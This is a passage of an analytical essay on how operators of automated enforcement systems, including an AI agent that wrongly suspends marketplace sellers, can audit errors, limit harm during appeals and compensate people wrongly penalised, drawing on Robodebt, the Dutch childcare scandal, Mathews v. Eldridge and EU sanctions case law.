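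The margin of error depends far more on the size of the sample than on the number of decisions. A sample of 2,000 cases would give almost the same margin for ten million decisions as for one million, so reviewers can check a smaller share of decisions as enforcement grows.

The audit's main weakness is that people who never appealed haven't told the reviewer their side. The seller's file would seem to support the suspension because it wouldn't include the storage firm's letter. The auditor therefore has to ask the people in the sample what happened. If reviewers miss half of the errors, they will estimate a true error rate of 3% as 1.5%, and a larger sample won't correct it.

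An overall error rate can also hide mistakes that fall on a small group. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that critics accuse Meta of censorship because its bans often hit queer and progressive accounts. Complaints alone can't establish whether such groups suffer more mistaken bans than others, and a general sample may not either. If a group accounts for 10,000 of the million decisions, the sample will include about 20 of those. Even if all 20 were right, the group's true error rate could be as high as about 14%. The auditor would need a separate, larger sample from that group.

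Short faults are also easy to miss, because a sample of 2,000 decisions spread over a year includes only five or six from any given day. SmarterArticles reports that Meta disclosed a bug that more than doubled wrongful enforcement for a very brief period in late 2025. A sudden jump in appeals would probably reveal such a bug sooner, so sampling and appeals work best together.

A sample also measures errors without correcting many of them. Only about 60 people would benefit directly, unless the operator used what it learned to find the other wrong decisions.

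### Test cases

One careful ruling can settle thousands of cases that involve the same mistake. Suppose 4,000 of the 24,000 uncorrected errors came from treating a shared warehouse as proof of common control. If a tribunal rejected that inference and the operator reopened every decision that relied on it, together they would correct as many errors as about 36,000 ordinary appeals.

Meta's Oversight Board works partly on this principle. The Board, which Meta created and funded, reviews the company's moderation decisions. Its *Public Comments Portal* explains that the Board can't hear every appeal and gives priority to cases that could affect many users.

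In June 2026, the Oversight Board agreed that Meta was right to permanently disable an Instagram account that had threatened a journalist, but its decision, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), raised "due process concerns" about how Meta disables accounts generally. The Board had received more than 750 public comments, many from users who could not appeal or never learned what they had done, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta’s own Oversight Board raises “due process concerns”* (2026). Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) quotes Board member Michael McConnell, who wrote that users often find the appeal mechanisms "opaque, impractical or unavailable".

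The case let the Board examine the whole practice, but its ruling did not restore anyone's account. The person in the test case had broken the rules, and the Board's wider recommendations do not bind Meta, as InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026) points out. A case in which Meta had clearly made a mistake would have put more pressure on the company, though it might have told the Board less about how Meta handles serious threats.

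A test case helps other people only if the operator must apply the result to them and can find them. Australian officials did not have to apply the tribunal rulings against Robodebt to other people's cases. If a fixed rule caused the error, a database search will list everyone the rule affected. But an agent may have considered the warehouse address in one case, ignored it in the next, and described it differently each time. Unless the operator recorded the evidence behind each decision in a searchable form, nobody will know which 4,000 people to contact. Errors with individual causes, such as a rival's fake complaints, will still need individual appeals.

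### Automatic reversal after a missed deadline

A deadline has little force if nothing happens when an operator misses it. Under an automatic reversal rule, the appellant wins unless the operator defends its decision in time.

Appeals Centre Europe applies such a rule through its default decisions, but they do not bind the platforms. Thousands of people won because the platform had sent nothing, and the platform could then ignore the ruling as well. The centre says that it gets messages from frustrated users every week, and that platforms don't consistently tell it whether they have carried out its decisions.

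Binding default decisions would also reinstate people who deserved their suspensions. The Centre upheld about 65% of the suspensions it was able to examine. If the remaining cases were similar, binding defaults would restore nearly two rightly suspended accounts for every wrongly suspended one. Those cases may differ, because the platforms chose which files to send and had more reason to send the ones they expected to win. They would also send many more files if not sending one meant losing the case.

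An operator can meet any deadline by immediately rejecting every appeal, as some Meta users believe the company did with theirs. The rule should therefore require the operator to supply its evidence by the deadline, as well as its answer.

### Collective complaints

Organisations can file many appeals together, which spares each person the work of appealing alone and may reveal a pattern. Three groups from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium submitted disputes to Appeals Centre Europe about hateful posts that platforms had left up. The Centre examined the posts in more than 1,000 of these disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them. It knows of only a handful of cases in which the platform then complied.

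The Centre also decides each dispute separately and does not comment on general policy in its decisions, so bulk complaints save it little time. The results can still help show risks across a whole platform. In March 2026 the European Commission and a board of national regulators invited the Centre to contribute to a report on such risks, and it sent them examples from the three groups' disputes. A regulator can act on such evidence, as the Dutch authority did against Uber. Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025 and opened 26 proceedings, according to InternetUA. Unjustified restrictions on accounts and services were the most common complaint.

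People whom a platform has wrongly suspended are harder to organise. Anyone can search for hateful posts, but a suspended account has disappeared from view, and its owner may have lost the means to contact others in the same position. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition about Meta's bans, but it can't show which signatories were innocent or whether the same fault affected them all. An organisation would need the operator's records to group them by what caused their bans.

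### Charging the operator for lost appeals

Charging the operator for each appeal it loses would make its mistakes expensive. Under the Digital Services Act's version of this, the platform must pay a certified body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses if the body rules for the user, but the user normally doesn't have to reimburse the platform if it wins. The platform therefore usually bears the cost either way and saves little by being right. A body that depends on these fees also has some reason to attract users by ruling in their favour, although nothing in the Centre's figures shows that the Centre has done so.

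Charging operators for each appeal they lose also rewards them for discouraging appeals. At €100 for each of the 6,000 lost appeals in the example, the operator would pay €600,000. It could save half of that by halving its error rate, which might take years, or by hiding the appeal form until only 10% of wrongly penalised people found it, which would leave 3,000 more errors uncorrected. Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms have made no progress on telling users clearly about dispute bodies.

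If the operator were charged for the number of mistakes estimated from a random sample, it would no longer save money by hiding the appeal form. At €20 for each of the estimated 30,000 mistakes, it would again owe €600,000, and the bill would fall only if it made fewer mistakes. With a sample of 2,000 decisions, the bill could range from about €450,000 to €750,000, which would give the operator good reason to dispute it. A sample of 8,000 would halve that range and take 4,000 hours to review, less than a sixth of the time needed for the appeals.

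## When should a penalty take effect, and what is owed if it was wrong?

An operator can impose a penalty before or after hearing from the person. Acting first stops a guilty person from moving money or doing more damage, but innocent people bear the penalty while they wait. The *Kadi* judgments let authorities give notice after an asset freeze because a freeze depends on surprise, but most enforcement decisions don't depend on it.

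It makes sense to impose a penalty immediately, rather than wait for an appeal, if qG > (1 − q)H. Here q is the probability that the decision is right, G is the loss that acting immediately prevents if the decision is right, and H is the harm, beyond what repayment can undo, that acting immediately causes if the decision is wrong.

Suppose a bank's software estimates a 30% chance that a £4,000 payment is a scam. The bank could not get the money back from a scammer, and a day's delay costs an innocent customer £40 on average. Holding the payment for a day prevents an expected loss of £1,200 at an expected cost of £28, so the bank should hold it, even though 70% of such holds will be mistakes.

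Now suppose a welfare agency thinks there is a 60% chance that a family is ineligible for the £300 a week it receives. A hearing would take four weeks. If the family is ineligible, the agency will have overpaid £1,200 and can recover half, so G is £600 and qG is £360. Stopping the payments first makes sense only if H is below £900. A family that misses four weeks of benefits may borrow at high interest or lose its home, so the agency should probably hear the family first, even though it is twice as likely as the bank to be right.

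### Mathews v. Eldridge

American courts make a similar comparison when they decide what kind of hearing the Constitution requires before the government takes something away. Their test comes from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency concluded from medical reports that he had recovered. It sent him its reasons and invited him to submit more evidence. He answered that the agency already had enough to show he was disabled, and it ended his benefits that July. He sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing first.

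Under the test, judges consider the private interest at stake, meaning what the person stands to lose. They also consider the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far extra procedure would reduce that risk. Finally, they consider the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a full hearing before officials ended welfare payments, because people on welfare might have nothing to live on while they waited. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it ruled by six votes to two that officials could stop disability benefits before such a hearing. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and the decisions relied mostly on doctors' written reports, so a hearing would add little. The judges also expected that most people would ask for a hearing if payments continued until it was held,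 and the cost might then come out of the money for other claimants.

The court accepted this result although people waited more than a year between losing their benefits and getting a decision after a hearing. But Eldridge had received a warning, a summary of the evidence and a chance to reply before he lost anything. The ruling would therefore give little support to an agency that stops payments without warning, as HMRC did in its Child Benefit crackdown.

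The test can be applied to the two automated decisions above. (The Constitution binds governments and not private banks, so for the bank it is only a useful checklist.)

| | Hold on a suspicious payment | End of a family's benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Private interest | Usually a short delay, but serious if the payment completes a house purchase | Food and rent |
| Risk of error and value of more procedure | Many holds are mistakes, but a phone call can settle most of them | Data matches can mislead, and a letter stating the facts would let the family correct them |
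| Interest of the bank or government | Money sent to a scammer is usually gone | A few weeks of payments, partly recoverable, plus the cost of hearings |
| Likely result | Hold the payment, then call the customer the same day | Send notice and consider the reply first, with a hearing if the facts are in dispute |

A hold that lasts for weeks belongs in the right-hand column. When the agent withheld £9,000 from the marketplace seller, the seller lost an income, much as the family would.

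### What the test leaves out

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised the test in the year of the judgment for valuing procedure mainly as a way to avoid mistakes. Holding a hearing also treats people as entitled to an answer, which matters even when the decision stays the same. If an agent became accurate enough, the test would seem to require almost no procedure because the risk of error would be tiny. Judges could count the wish to be heard as part of the private interest, but in Eldridge's case they described his only interest as uninterrupted income.

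The test also depends on an error rate that operators seldom know. The two sides in *Mathews v. Eldridge* gave figures from 3.3% to 58.6%. Judges reversed 58.6% of the decisions brought to them by people who had already lost one appeal. Reversals at all stages made up 12.2% of all decisions against claimants, or 3.3% excluding those the agency corrected at the first stage, typically within two months. The two lower figures treat every decision that was not appealed as correct. Even the reversals were hard to interpret, because 30% to 40% of appealed cases involved a new medical examination. The US Supreme Court sensibly called such statistics relevant but not controlling, though it had no better measure. An operator today could get one by reviewing a random sample of its decisions.

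Averages can also hide severe harm. The majority in Mathews v. Eldridge reasoned that procedures should suit typical cases rather than rare exceptions. It added that disabled workers could often turn to savings or other public assistance, which Justice Brennan called speculative in his dissent. Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

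### Limiting the harm during an appeal

An operator that has to act first can choose a penalty that does less damage if the decision was wrong. The simplest is a short hold that lapses unless someone confirms it. Since October 2024, British banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been able to delay a payment for up to an extra 72 hours. They must normally tell the customer why, and they are liable for any interest or charges the delay causes.

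The marketplace could limit its agent's suspensions to three days unless an employee reads the seller's reply and confirms the suspension. Suppose the agent wrongly suspends 30,000 sellers, and an ordinary appeal takes 30 days and always succeeds. The sellers lose a total of 900,000 days of trading. If employees catch half of the mistakes on the third day and the other sellers wait for their appeals, the total falls to 495,000. The marketplace would also have to stop its agent from renewing each suspension when it expires, for example by requiring new evidence.

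Partial restrictions cover only what is in dispute. If the complaints concern handbags, the marketplace can remove the handbags and let the seller ship everything else. If the disputed orders are worth £600, it can hold back £600, plus perhaps a reserve for further refunds, instead of £9,000.

Exemptions protect the money people need to live on. The UN terrorist freeze has had them since December 2002, more than a year after the committee listed the three Swedes. A government that wants to release money for basic expenses, such as food, rent, medicine or legal fees, must notify the committee. It can go ahead if the committee doesn't object within three working days, so delay alone cannot block the money. Larger, "extraordinary" expenses need the committee's approval.

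At first only governments could apply for exemptions. In November 2012 the Like-Minded States, a group of mostly European governments, proposed letting listed people request them directly through the Ombudsperson, according to the Charity & Security Network. The following month the Security Council let listed people apply through the Focal Point if they had first asked the country where they lived. A marketplace could similarly release enough of a seller's income each week to cover rent and wages.

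An operator also has to keep the data it would need to reverse a decision. If the marketplace deletes the seller's product pages and customer reviews along with the account, a successful appeal will restore the account without them. To cover the Digital Services Act's time limits for complaints and outside review, a platform would need to keep a suspended account's data for at least nine months, and longer if its own review was slow. It can lock the data so that nobody uses them for anything else.

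A stay of enforcement postpones the penalty until the appeal is over. Stays suit debts particularly well, because the operator loses little by waiting if the debt is real. A stay would have stopped Michigan from taking Grant Bauserman's tax refund before it had properly considered his objection. Stays are harder to justify for benefits, since the agency may never recover what it pays out during the appeal. A lower court did restore Eldridge's benefits while it heard his case. To discourage appeals meant only to delay a penalty, an agency could grant an automatic stay to people who identify a specific fact as wrong, and decide those appeals first.

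### Decisions that expire

Interim measures end with the appeal, but a person who never appeals can stay on a list for decades. In 2012, the Like-Minded States proposed that some UN listings expire after 36 months unless the committee renewed them. The Security Council did not adopt this for the terrorist list. Instead, the committee reviews some entries every year, including those it has not reviewed for at least three years and those of people who have reportedly died.

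If nobody acts, a listing with an expiry date ends, whereas a listing under periodic review stays until the committee decides to remove it. This is how the entry for an al-Qaeda courier who had reportedly died in 2012 survived a review in 2021. Biersteker and van den Herik describe transparency and fairness as the reasons for periodic assessment, since the authority has to keep justifying a listing and adapt it as a conflict changes. A review achieves little of this if a listing stays only because nobody proposed removing it.

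Expiry also has drawbacks. With about 340 names on the list, the committee would have to reconsider around 113 a year, and a deadlock could take someone dangerous off the list. An authority can also renew listings out of habit, as the EU Council did when it renewed Dmitry Pumpyanskiy's every six months on nearly the same grounds.

An operator with a million suspensions would be tempted to let software renew them all. Expiry dates would then help only if each renewal required evidence newer than the original decision. Expiry dates may be most useful for records that outlast a suspension. In Britain, for example, a fraud marker on the Cifas database, which banks and other companies share, normally lasts six years. A marker based on one agent's guess about a warehouse could reasonably expire much sooner unless somebody had checked it.

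### Undoing the decision and its copies

Pi and Proctor mention a distinction between restorative redress, which tries to undo the harm to the person, and retributive redress, which punishes whoever caused it. The €825 million fine on Uber was retributive, and the suspended drivers received none of it. Restorative redress starts with reversing the decision from the date it was made. The seller would get back the account, its history and the £9,000, ideally with interest.

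The next step is to correct the copies of the fraud marker. The marketplace sent the marker to the payment company, which may have passed it to banks. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects or erases someone's data to tell every recipient of the data about the change, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The person can also ask who the recipients were. But the article does not require the payment company to reopen an account it closed because of the marker.

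To correct the copies properly, the marketplace would need a log of everyone who received the marker. It would send each recipient a retraction that identified the original message, and ask them to confirm that they had deleted the marker and to say what they had done because of it. The seller should get a letter to show to any company further down the chain.

The marketplace also has to remove the mistake from the records, memory and training examples that its agent uses. The agent compared the seller with accounts it had previously closed for fraud. If the seller's wrongly closed account stayed among them, the next client of the same storage firm would match three closed accounts instead of two.

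### Apologies

The Netherlands has made the most thorough effort to give people an explanation as well as money. According to a progress report from the Dutch finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026), each parent in the full assessment gets a personal case worker. The case worker writes down the parent's story, explains what the tax office did in each year, and apologises on behalf of the state if it wronged them. Parents have rated this contact well in surveys.

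An apology is much easier to give when it comes without an explanation or is for somebody else's conduct. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Rowland, Australia's attorney-general, called Robodebt "illegal and immoral" but blamed the policies of the previous government, her political opponents. She acknowledged the victims' innocence but did not tell any of them how the department had calculated their debt or why it had ignored their objections.

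### What Robodebt's victims received

The Australian government has settled with Robodebt's victims twice. In November 2020 it agreed to repay A$751 million in unlawfully collected debts and to add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. It had already begun the refunds that year. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* describes the extra payments, made in September 2022, as similar to the interest people could have earned on the money. At 5% a year, someone who had repaid A$2,000 and waited three years for a refund would have earned about A$300. Such a payment doesn't compensate for distress, debt collectors' calls or the cost of any borrowing.

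The court approved that settlement in 2021, before the Royal Commission had uncovered what officials knew, according to SBS. Two victims appealed in 2024, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. About 125,000 people registered for a share, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. That averages A$3,800 each. The government had made unlawful claims against about 433,000 people. Some of them may not have been eligible, but many who were may have missed the notice or the final deadline in May 2026.

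According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, claimants could choose a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment, with payments starting in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began. The settlement also includes A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, which is about 13 cents for every dollar of compensation.

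Compensation can reduce a person's other benefits, because welfare agencies usually count it as income. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* announces changes to stop the payments counting as income. Claimants who save the money must still report the higher bank balance. Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to the Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

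### What Dutch parents received

The Dutch scheme pays far more per person, with at least €30,000 for every parent recognised as a victim of the childcare allowance scandal. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and officials had recognised 43,753. The scheme adds 25% of the amount a parent lost, for financial harm, and €500 for every half-year of distress, from the first bad news to the compensation decision.

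For example, a parent who lost €10,000 and waited 12 years would receive €2,500 for financial harm and €12,000 for distress. With the original €10,000, that comes to €24,500, so she would get the €30,000 minimum. About 60% of recognised parents received the minimum and the rest received more, according to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament. The average was about €40,400, and the total exceeded €1.7 billion by the end of 2025.

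The minimum payment let officials pay many people after a quick first check, but the check missed many victims. Officials recognised about 14,740 more parents, a third of all those recognised, in the full assessment, when they had more time and heard the parent's story. Nearly all the full assessments were complete by the end of 2025, two years after applications closed.

Parents who lost more than this, such as a house or a business, can claim additional compensation. More than 20,000 had done so by June 2026, and the government expected about 26,000. A committee used to assess these losses individually. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the minister responsible, estimates that the committee would have needed at least another ten to twenty years to finish. The government has therefore moved the waiting parents to two faster routes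 that use standard amounts for each kind of harm.

Even these two routes may miss the government's target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. One is an online service that makes an offer after about a month. The other is SGH, a foundation that listens to the parent's story and takes about three times as long. Four in five parents choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). SGH completes about 300 claims a month but needs to complete at least 675. At 300 a month, the 7,250 claims it had in July would take two years, not counting new ones. In October the minister told parliament that the target was still under pressure, according to 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026).

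Parents could claim money when officials missed a deadline, but in June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these payments no longer worked as an incentive, because the officials were too far behind for a penalty to speed them up.

### What Michigan paid

Michigan refunded about $21 million after it reviewed its automated fraud findings in 2017. The refunds returned the money the agency had taken but did not compensate people for evictions, bankruptcies or ruined credit. Bauserman's class action sought damages. The state argued for years that it could not be sued for them, but the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that it could. Three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million, seven years after Bauserman sued.

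The lawsuit concerned only people whose money the agency had seized. Someone falsely accused of fraud who won an appeal before losing any money could have spent months fighting the finding and received nothing from the settlement.

### Individual assessment or flat payments

Combining flat payments with individual assessment can work better than using either alone. Flat payments are quick and spare people from documenting painful years, but they overpay some and underpay others. Individual assessment can match the payment to the loss, but it takes time and requires proof.

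Suppose an operator wrongly suspended 30,000 people, of whom 24,000 lost €500 each and 6,000 lost €3,000 each. An individual assessment costs €300, and the operator can complete 500 a month.

| Scheme | Compensation | Cost of assessment | Time for assessments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 for everyone | €30 million | None | None | 24,000 people get €500 too much and 6,000 get €2,000 too little |
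| Individual assessment for everyone | €30 million | €9 million | 5 years | Everyone gets the right amount if the assessors make no mistakes |
| €500 at once, with assessment for larger losses | €30 million | €1.8 million | 1 year | The same, if only people with larger losses ask for assessment |

The last condition is hard to meet. Some people with small losses will ask for an assessment anyway, and some with large losses will accept the flat payment because they need money now or have no documents. Robodebt's claimants faced this choice, since an individual assessment meant waiting at least another year. An operator could reduce the pressure to accept the flat payment by paying it immediately and deducting it from any later award.

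The burden of proof also affects who gets the right amount. Since the summer of 2026, Dutch parents whose losses exceed the standard amounts have been able to request an individual calculation, but they must show that the allowance scandal caused the loss and how large it was. Many are trying to document events from more than ten years ago. SGH says its own method has cost more than planned partly because the ministry wants so many documents as proof of harm.

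Making claims easier to prove also lets through more mistaken ones. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 Dutch parents had wrongly received compensation, which would total €600 million at the minimum payment. The minister called the report incorrect and incomplete, because the tax office's postal records show only that it sent a standard letter, not how a parent replied. She refused to reassess everyone, partly because it would alarm parents whom the state had promised not to investigate again. The true number is therefore unknown. But the tax office had failed to keep a reliable record of each case, and it would have been unfair to make parents bear the consequences a second time.

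Most parents chose SGH over a website that was three times as fast. They may distrust the ministry that runs the website, or expect more money from SGH. They may also want somebody to listen, which neither a flat payment nor an accurate calculation provides.

### Damages for a wrongful sanctions listing

People who overturn an EU sanctions listing can get compensation only if they show that the EU committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, that they suffered actual damage, and that the breach caused the damage.

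Many annulments do not meet the first condition. An EU court annulled the listing of an Iranian bank, Bank Refah Kargaran, because the EU Council had not given adequate reasons. The bank sued for damages and lost, and in 2020 the Court of Justice confirmed that inadequate reasons do not by themselves make the EU liable. The rule is understandable, because a badly explained listing may still be justified. But it also means that an authority can ignore the procedural rights Kadi won in 2008 without owing damages for doing so.

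Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian company, did better. The EU Council listed it in 2011 for supplying equipment to a nuclear site, but had no evidence that it had done so. In 2014 the General Court held that this breach was serious enough to justify compensation, because an authority has no discretion to list someone without evidence. It awarded the company €50,000 for the damage to its reputation. The company had also claimed millions of euros for lost business, but the court found that it had not proved how much it had lost or that the listing was the cause. The Court of Justice upheld both parts of the decision in 2017.

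The third condition would be just as hard for the marketplace seller to meet. Sales may fall because of a suspension, a bad season or a new competitor, and the marketplace has the figures it could use to tell these causes apart. It could compare the seller's earnings with those of similar sellers during the same weeks and pay the difference without waiting for a lawsuit.

### Repairing the rule for others

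Compensation makes up for past harm to the people who receive it, but the storage firm's other clients remain at risk until the marketplace changes how its agent treats a shared address. A programmer can correct a fixed rule by deleting the faulty line, but adding "do not treat a shared warehouse as proof" to an agent's instructions may not work, because instructions do not fully control what a language model does.

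The marketplace could test the change by running the corrected agent several times on saved case files from wrongful suspensions that involved shared addresses and from some correct suspensions in the same period. The change works if the agent clears the innocent sellers and still catches the counterfeiters. The marketplace should then reopen older suspensions that relied on the same inference, including those that nobody appealed, and keep the test files so that it can repeat the test whenever it replaces the model.
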